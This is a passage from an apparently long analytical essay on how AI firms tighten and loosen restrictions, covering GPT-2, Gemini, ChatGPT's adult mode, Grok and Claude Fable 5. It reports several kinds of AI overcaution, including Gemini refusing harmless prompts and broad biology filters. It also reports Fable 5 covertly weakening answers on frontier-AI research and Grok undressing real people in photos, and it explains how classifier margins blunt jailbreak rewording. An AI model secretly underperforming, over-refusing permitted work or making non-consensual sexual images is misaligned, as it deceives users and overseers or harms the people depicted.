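### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, but in February it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. The largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI set no date for releasing the other three and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and introduced the term "staged release". It published the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November.

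Between release stages, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. The Cornell group asked people how credible they found news stories written by each version. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This was a judgment about uplift, because propagandists could already download the 774-million version after August, and withholding the full model denied them only another 0.19 points of credibility.

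Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. In August OpenAI had said that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, but by November its best one was about 95% accurate. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a site are machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate on both human and machine posts catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts are false positives.

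OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because it had found little misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

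Blocking prevents developers from collecting evidence of how people would use a model. Releasing the model in stages partly solves this problem, because developers can see what people do with each smaller version. That evidence is indirect, though, since spammers who ignore a weak model may still want a better one.

### Why the limit on GPT-2 ended

OpenAI was also losing the ability to withhold the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a copy of the full model and planned to publish it on July 1, 2019, unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in computing and said that neither student had worked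 on language models before. Google donated computing to both projects.

OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 before anyone had released a full-size copy, so it wasn't simply following its rivals. By November others had released larger models, and the final release took less courage than the two before it.

Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the episode after five years in *Import AI 375* (2024). He thought that the predicted misuses had all happened, but mostly much later and with far better models, and that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to copy it. The claim about copying is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but Solaiman and colleagues did report that the Brown group published its model partly to show that it could be done. People were still downloading the Brown students' dataset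 nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. If a model becomes 200 times cheaper to train in five years, a restriction on its release will stop working even if no one lifts it.

Critics had objected from the start. EFF, a digital rights group, complained in February 2019 that OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to journalists but not to academics, and had listed dangers without a real risk assessment. It also attacked OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. Fake news has no such fix, so there would be no clear point at which to end the secrecy.

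In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued that the best defense against a deceptive technology is for everyone to know about it. Zhang thought Photoshop did little damage because people learned to doubt photographs. This argument is more convincing for propaganda than for spam, which can work even if it fools only a few of its many recipients. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible but wanted OpenAI to commit to a specific release date.

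OpenAI never set its limits on GPT-2 to expire automatically. The six-month deadline was for a discussion, and if OpenAI had then done nothing, the larger models would have stayed private. But it published its report in August as promised, along with a plan to release the full model in "a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Because the plan was public, outsiders could hold OpenAI to it.

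The outside researchers helped too, although OpenAI chose them and could have refused them later models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that researchers needn't fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Staged release also depends on the model not leaking early. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

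GPT-2 is a clear counterexample to a true ratchet. It also fits poorly with the lag claim's pattern of few, large loosenings, since OpenAI tightened once and loosened three times in nine months. The mildest claim fits best, because Clark's account suggests that the limit was stricter than necessary but loosened as evidence came in. Unequal blame doesn't explain the strictness well, though, because the people this limit frustrated were AI researchers with blogs and large audiences, and they loudly blamed OpenAI for withholding the model.

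This limit ended, but OpenAI continued to withhold weights. It never published those of GPT-3, the next model in the series, and released no other open-weight language model until August 2025. By then it was selling access to its models, so safety was no longer its only reason to keep them private.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive responsible for search, described this as a temporary pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong.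 We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan on two causes. Google had tuned the model to show a wide range of people but had failed to exclude requests where that made no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Part of the fault was therefore over-refusal, and Google responded by refusing a whole category of requests.

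Google set no end date for the pause. The feature would return only after Google had improved it significantly, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's growing pains* (2024). Michigan Public quoted a note in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees they would keep working on Gemini "for however long it takes".

In late August 2024, six months after the pause, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users who wrote in English. According to 9to5Google, Google said it had improved its tests and had people try to make the system misbehave. Google still barred realistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, and very violent or sexual scenes.

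The list of rules got longer while the restriction loosened, as happened when countries replaced short bans on abortion with detailed conditions. Google went further in August 2025, when it gave free users an image editor, nicknamed Nano Banana, that could put a real person from a photo into a new scene.

This history fits the lag claim. Google tightened within days of the complaints, then took six months to restore the feature for some users and longer for the rest. Google had a real fault to fix, so the delay alone isn't evidence of timidity. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Google published no findings along the way, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the feature had been ready sooner.

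### Gemini and elections

Google announced in December 2023 that it would limit what its chatbot said about elections. It repeated the announcement in February 2024 for the European Parliament elections and in March for India's. By March it was applying the limits worldwide. Google's India team said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution", according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

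In February, an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after Gemini answered a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Days before Google's March announcement, India also told technology firms to get government permission before launching new AI models, as TechCrunch noted.

The limits covered much more than voting. Gemini wouldn't answer "who is Donald Trump", saying it was still learning how to answer and "In the meantime, try Google Search." TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes answered misspelled questions, which suggests that the filter worked at least partly by matching words. In July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally, Gemini also refused questions about the attack, citing its policy on "elections and political figures", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination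 attempt*.

CryptoSlate's *Google blocks Gemini from responding to political queries globally following India controversy* quoted a Google spokesperson who explained the limits as preparation for "the many elections happening around the world in 2024". But TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025) reported that the limits were still in place in March 2025, after those elections, although OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their models to handle political questions. When Gemini did answer, it sometimes misidentified the president and vice president. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025), published eight days later, also listed politics among the subjects that Gemini avoided.

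Those errors could be a reason to keep the limits, since a chatbot that can't correctly name the president shouldn't give advice on elections. But that would be a different reason from the one Google gave in 2024. If a company can replace an expired reason with a new one, a restriction can last indefinitely even though each reason is temporary.

Up to March 2025, the record is consistent with either a long lag or a true ratchet. The original reason for the limits had weakened four months earlier, when the United States voted, but Google hadn't loosened them. Google took longer than that to bring back pictures of people, so the delay is too short to establish a ratchet. If Google has made any real loosening since then, this was a lag.

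### Complaints about Gemini's filters in 2026

In late August 2026, Gemini users began complaining that the app had become much stricter. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects examples from Google's forums. Writers said the app blocked scenes mentioning blood or injury, and one user said it treated a question about converting a document's format as a security risk. The article links the change to an update released around August 26, with notes that mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". It adds that the app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

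This is weak evidence. The article gives two dates for one of its main sources, a user's safety report, and the later date falls after the article's publication. Angry users are also more likely than satisfied ones to leave a review. The complaints make it likely that Gemini refused some harmless requests, but nobody in the article compared refusal rates before and after the update.

A restriction in Google Photos is better documented. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 7, 2026) reported that the app was blocking searches for "cannabis" and similar words, even in places where the drug is legal. People were searching their own photos, so the results would have given them nothing they didn't already have. H in the blocking rule was therefore close to zero, and no plausible amount of caution about real harm would justify the block, which more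 likely came from a crude word filter.

Developers had earlier complained that Google replaced a Gemini model without notice, and that the new version refused to process accounts of abuse. Techzine reported that this disabled an app for people with post-traumatic stress. When a restriction comes with an update like this, users may not know whether Google intended it, and Google has made no promise about ending it. If the August 2026 change was a real tightening, three months is too short to tell whether the restriction will be lifted late or will stay.

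### Why some of these limits ended

| Limit | End date | Stated condition for ending | Announced reviewer | Who pressed for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None, but a public discussion due after six months | From August, no alarming findings or misuse | OpenAI, with four research groups | AI researchers and EFF |
| Gemini's pictures of people | None | Significant improvement | None outside Google | Users who wanted the feature back |
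| Gemini's election answers | None, though Google cited the 2024 elections | None | None | Mostly journalists |
| Gemini's filters, August 2026 | None | None | None | Writers and other app users |

Before OpenAI released GPT-2 and Google restored pictures of people in Gemini, each company had said what would have to happen first, and its staff could work toward that condition. Neither limit had an end date, so a date can't explain why the companies lifted them. Google's election limits had neither an end date nor such a condition. Waiting until elections are over doesn't work as a condition for a worldwide product, because some country is nearly always about to vote.

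The companies' commercial interests differed too. An image generator that can't draw people is obviously worse than its rivals, and Google was trying to sell subscriptions. Refusing political questions hurt Google less, because Gemini sent the user to Google Search, where Google also earns money. This lowered B in the blocking rule, which weakened Google's reason to loosen the restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic had no long-established search business to send people to, which may be one reason they relaxed their models' political restrictions sooner.

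Four cases from two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and politics is also especially risky for Google because the politicians it might offend can regulate it. But Google could have given the election limits a workable expiry date by ending them in each country, say, a month after its vote. Americans could then have asked Gemini about their own politicians again in December 2024.

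## Sexual content in ChatGPT and Grok

In 2025 OpenAI and xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, both tried to loosen their restrictions on sexual content. OpenAI promised erotica for adults, postponed it twice and then shelved it. xAI let its chatbot, Grok, make sexual images, and added limits only after users had digitally undressed large numbers of real people with it.

OpenAI's restriction dates from 2021. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety there, explained in *The New York Times* in October 2025 that staff had discovered players of a text adventure game built on OpenAI's technology were using it for sexual fantasies, some of them about children. OpenAI responded by prohibiting erotic uses, which also stopped adults from writing sexual content about adults.

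### OpenAI's changes of course

The Model Spec is OpenAI's set of written rules for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version banned sexual content involving minors but allowed erotica in some contexts, such as fiction. It noted that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and said OpenAI was exploring how to offer one while still forbidding sexual deepfakes. In March OpenAI released a new image generator with looser rules that let it depict public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, wrote at the time that broad restrictions always feel safest and that it is easy to overlook the everyday value users lose because of them. Her argument is a large part of the ratchet claim, and she made it as OpenAI was loosening its rules.

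The text rules soon did not work as intended. In April, TechCrunch found that ChatGPT would write explicit erotica for accounts registered to minors. OpenAI called this a bug and promised to fix it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide that month. On August 26 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their child more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

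OpenAI tightened its restrictions within weeks. By the end of September it had added parental controls and begun moving some sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. It had also announced that ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in fiction.

In October the parents amended their complaint to say that OpenAI had weakened its rules before Raine died. They pointed out that the February Model Spec had moved suicide from a list of prohibited subjects to a list of risky situations in which ChatGPT should take care. As the ratchet claim predicts, a death led people to look for whoever had loosened a rule. The change may still have been sensible, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

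On October 14, seven weeks after the lawsuit, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful to people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI now had better tools and would relax the restrictions in most cases. In December, it would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults".

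The press called the feature "adult mode". OpenAI did not release it in December and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI delayed it again to work on higher priorities, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). On March 25 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put it on hold indefinitely. In September the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

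### What age prediction could and couldn't do

Age prediction was supposed to let OpenAI loosen its rules only for adults. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age, the hours when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the restrictions for teenagers. Adults who are restricted by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

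Here, a false negative is a minor who gets erotica, and a false positive is an adult whom ChatGPT refuses. The Next Web put the system's overall error rate at about 10%. More importantly, The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the system took minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With 100 million underage users a week, about 12 million would have passed as adults. Even if only one in ten of them had asked for erotica, that would be 1.2 million children a week.

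OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring more certainty before treating anyone as an adult, but then it would turn away more real adults. The rough estimate of this tradeoff below assumes 100 million minors and 800 million adults, a system that misjudges 10% of adults when it misjudges 12% of minors, and scores that follow a bell curve of the same width in each group.

| Minors taken for adults | Minors let in per week | Adults taken for minors | Adults let in per minor let in |
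|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 10% | 60 |
| 5% | 5 million | 21% | about 127 |
| 1% | 1 million | 45% | about 440 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 74% | about 2,100 |

Without an age check, there would be eight adults for each minor. If adults and minors are equally likely to ask for erotica, a company that weighs harms and benefits equally should allow it when the harm to one minor is smaller than the total benefit to the adults admitted per minor. Suppose the harm to a minor is 50 times the benefit to an adult. The company should then block erotica without age prediction, but allow it, by a small margin, with the 12% system. A company that weighs harm ten times as heavily because it would be blamed for it would require 500 adults per minor, which it could reach only by turning away nearly half of all adults.

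Those adults could still get in by proving their age, but that would mean giving up some privacy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers may have obtained identity photos it had collected from about 70,000 users to settle disputes about age.

OpenAI could also have used a form of trusted access, requiring an identity document only from people who wanted erotica. Altman had promised erotica to "verified adults", but The Next Web reported that OpenAI was relying on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. Errors in age prediction were therefore a good reason not to launch adult mode as planned, but they don't fully explain why OpenAI dropped it.

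### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode. Its members worried about unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and one warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how erotica fit the company's charter commitment to build AI that benefits humanity. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) adds that staff had debated scrapping the feature when OpenAI was only delaying it.

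OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to train them to produce it reliably. When the engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. This technical difficulty supports the lag claim without relying on blame as an explanation.

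Investors objected that OpenAI was risking its reputation for a "relatively small upside". By then the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them among its main business risks in a document for investors.

OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. It gave no deadline and didn't say what result would lead it to launch the feature. The hold therefore resembles Google's limits on election answers more than OpenAI's limits on GPT-2. Until OpenAI launches the feature, it can't study how its own users respond, but it could study users of other companies' erotic chatbots, which have existed for years.

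### Grok's image features

xAI had more to gain from sexual content. For much of 2025 Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation, describe how Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with the chatbot. xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's outputs, so that it wouldn't learn to make more. By summer it had dropped that advice. In July it released Ani, an anime-style companion with instructions to act jealous and aroused, and in August it released an image and video tool, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" mode that made sexualized clips.

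One staff member told the *Post* that users had frequently asked Grok to "undress" someone from spring 2025 onward, and estimated that it complied with about 90% of these requests. Safety teams at X, the social network that xAI had taken over in March 2025, repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of the year, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Herald Business, citing The Information, reported that it had about six by the end of 2025.

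In December xAI built its image editor into X. Users could then reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appeared publicly on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made there between December 29 and January 8. It estimated from the sample that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized and that 23,000 appeared to show children (Silverman 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

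The estimate for children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between about 18,500 and 27,500. Judging age from a picture adds more error. The Decoder cites another estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images in nine days, about a quarter fewer per day than the first overall estimate. The research group AI Forensics examined an overlapping period and found that 81% of the images showing people in minimal clothing were of women, according to Computer Weekly.

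These counts cover only what appeared on X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and disclosed that xAI's models had made 10 billion images a month in the first quarter. At that rate, outsiders could see roughly a thousandth of the output.

xAI first limited the tool on X to paying subscribers, and critics replied that it was now charging for abuse. It then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. On January 14 X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app, as the *Post* found.

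Musk kept much of the looser policy. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post from the same day in which he wrote that Grok should still allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. xAI therefore responded to a scandal with a fairly narrow restriction, whereas a company acting mainly out of fear might have banned nudity altogether.

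The new limits also didn't always work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized pictures of people even when users said those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting such deepfakes in June.

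### What regulators did

Governments reacted within days, but by early December 2026 they had settled little. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first. They blocked Grok in January and lifted the blocks within weeks, soon after X promised the better safeguards they had asked for.

In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator discovered during the investigation that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and that X fixed this. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It has made no findings, but it could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because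 British law doesn't cover that.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

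That same week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or needs to enforce those it has. Legislators passed the new ban before the Commission had finished a case under the existing law, which suggests one way that rules accumulate.

Canada's privacy watchdog found in June that Grok had violated privacy law by enabling deepfakes of people who hadn't consented (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January demanding that it stop generating such images and remove those that remained (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*). Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries on November 23. Virginia's law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each willful violation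 and Oregon's up to $25,000, but the total will depend on what the courts count as one violation.

### Does blame explain what the companies did?

In both cases, people could identify who had loosened the restriction. Raine's parents sued Altman as well as OpenAI. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia's complaint accuses Musk of leading a strategy built on sexual content. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on December 1 that New Mexico had then sued Musk by name, along with the companies.

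But the prospect of blame didn't stop Altman or Musk from loosening restrictions. Altman promised erotica seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, and Musk went ahead despite the safety teams' warnings. Unlike a drug reviewer, Musk had no superior to fear, and he may also have cared less about public disapproval than most executives do.

Musk's companies have also tried to shift the blame to users. A company spokesperson quoted by Silverman said the people who made abusive images had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". In July xAI sued a user over prohibited deepfakes, according to Sostav's *xAI подала в суд на пользователя за создание запрещенных дипфейков* (2026). Both states reply that the safeguards were weak by design. If courts accept the companies' argument, executives will have less reason to fear blame for a permissive product.

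Blame had more influence at OpenAI, mainly through investors, who had noticed that one scandal could cost more than erotica would earn. Their concern was both a fear of blame and an ordinary commercial judgment.

Commercial pressure explains much of the difference in outcome. OpenAI already had the most popular chatbot and wanted business customers, so erotica offered it little. xAI's product trailed its rivals. Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19, 2026, were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Some of those people may only have been curious about a scandal in the news, but sexual content seems to have kept users coming back. In June, two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic was pornographic or otherwise unsuitable for work. Under the blocking rule, the companies could face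 equal blame for harm and still choose differently, because xAI would have lost much more business by blocking.

Adults who wanted erotica from ChatGPT had asked for it in feedback on the Model Spec, and for a few months the chief executive supported them. But in the published accounts of the March decision, nearly all the staff, advisers and investors who spoke up opposed adult mode, and no organization represented the adults who had wanted it. Those adults could go to Grok or to smaller erotic chatbots, so OpenAI would notice their leaving mostly through lost subscriptions. People who wanted Grok to make sexual images had the support of Musk, who owned the company and set its policy.

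### Were the restrictions right anyway?

If OpenAI and xAI had good reasons for the restrictions they kept or added, these cases aren't evidence of a ratchet, no matter how frightened people were. The reasons were strongest for sexual edits of real people's photos. The person in the photo gains nothing from the edit and never agreed to it, so the principle of treating adult users like adults doesn't justify allowing it. The targets included children and Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk.

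The uplift rose sharply when X added the editor to Grok, and the ideal level of restriction rose with it. Other tools could already undress people in photos, so an xAI supporter could argue that Grok added little. A Pennsylvania mother told Silverman that a classmate had allegedly used a different app to make sexualized videos of her daughter and four other girls. But Grok worked on the same site where the victims' photos and the audience already were, and users only had to post a short reply. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the *Post* that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services. The January limits will block some harmless edits, such as a swimsuit seller's changes to a picture of a consenting model, but that loss is small compared with 23,000 apparent images of children in 11 days.

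Protecting minors is also a strong reason for delaying adult mode, at least in the form OpenAI planned. Written erotica is easy to find elsewhere, which limits how much adult mode would add to minors' access. But unlike a story on a website, a chatbot remembers the child, replies at any hour and can present itself as a partner. An adviser who had followed the Raine case had good reason to take this risk seriously.

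The argument from emotional dependence is less certain. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. In a study with OpenAI published that March, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Neither result shows that erotica would make dependence worse. The risk also falls mainly on adults who choose to use erotica, so people who give adults' choices a lot of weight will want better evidence before accepting a ban.

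OpenAI had planned to loosen its restriction on sexual content because it expected to tell adults from minors reliably, but it couldn't yet do so. The main reason for the restriction had therefore not weakened, and an even-handed company might also have kept the restriction. It would begin to look like a ratchet if OpenAI could check ages reliably and its research found little harm to adults, but it still didn't allow them any sexual content.

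In August 2026 OpenAI instead tightened the rules for minors alone. Its ChatGPT for Teens has stricter defaults on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content for users it identifies as 13 to 17. These defaults might not make adults safer, since a frank answer about eating disorders might endanger a 14-year-old but help an adult in recovery. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, is therefore too quick to call the teen version an admission that OpenAI could make the adult version safer and chooses not to. Separate rules by age would also let OpenAI protect children without restricting everyone.

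In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the safeguards OpenAI had advertised weren't working as promised. OpenAI has a good reason not to release adult mode until those safeguards work.

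## Claude Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters

OpenAI shelved adult mode partly because it couldn't reliably keep children out. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it couldn't reliably tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. It released Claude Fable 5 anyway, with a filter that blocked nearly all biology questions, and promised to narrow the filter later.

In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, from the public because it was so much more capable than previous models. Only a few partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It gave those partners Mythos 5, which ran without the cybersecurity filters, and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with the filters on, to everyone. The public could now use a model of this class for most purposes, but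 Fable 5's filters covered far more of biology than those on earlier Claude models.

### How the filters block a request

To build a classifier, Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a set of rules that separates allowed content from blocked content. It then writes training examples from those rules and trains a small AI system on them. The cybersecurity filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1. A probe screens every request using the numbers the main model computes while processing the text. If the probe flags something, a second AI model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it.

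Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin and says the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch.

The margin helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. In a simplified example, a classifier scores each request for risk from 0 to 100, and requests become harmful at 60. With no margin, the filter blocks everything from 60 up. Someone who finds wording that lowers a score by 15 points can then get an answer to a harmful request that should have scored 70. If the filter blocks everything from 40 up, the same wording works only on requests that should have scored below 55, and none of those are harmful. But the filter then also blocks every honest request that scores between 40 and 60.

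When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so a biologist could hit the filter in every session without changing it much.

### Why the biology filter was so broad

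Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic said it went further with Claude Fable 5 because it was worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and because the model had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and they beat specialized protein models without any training for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but a similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

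Anthropic admitted at the time that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

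This is a reasonable defense. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got the same answers they would have had if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, and everyone else got a better model sooner. The danger was also real. In September the company judged that the next version could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. But the defense weakens the longer a broad filter stays, because the alternative was a delay of only a few weeks.

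Anthropic also made its filters easier to loosen later when it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Staff could read blocked requests and see which were harmless. In September, Anthropic let eligible business customers opt out of this storage while it built a system to keep the data on the customers' own servers. The opt-out gave those customers more privacy but left Anthropic with less evidence for narrowing its filters.

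### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 had one restriction that gave users no notice. In the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier (most advanced) language models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

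Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access underhandedly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests did.

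*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. The company told Goldman that users might now see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

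The protest therefore probably made the restriction broader, at least for a while. It may still have left researchers better off, because a secretly weakened answer does more harm than an open refusal. A researcher who doesn't know an answer was weakened may spend days on bad code, or drop a good idea because it seemed not to work. Suppose the hidden limit wrongly affected 1 in 10,000 harmless requests and each affected user lost ten hours, while a visible limit wrongly affected 5 in 10,000 and each affected user lost one hour. The visible limit would waste half as much time overall, even though it wrongly affected five times as many requests.

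Hiding a restriction also removes the main pressure to loosen it, since people can't complain about a block they don't know about. If Anthropic had left this limit out of the system card, it might have lasted for years without anyone outside the company being able to tell what harm it did.

Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic said it was targeting frontier-scale data pipelines and low-level programming for certain non-standard chips, to keep foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to speed up rival models. Anthropic did not mention this filter when it loosened its others in September.

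### The export-control order

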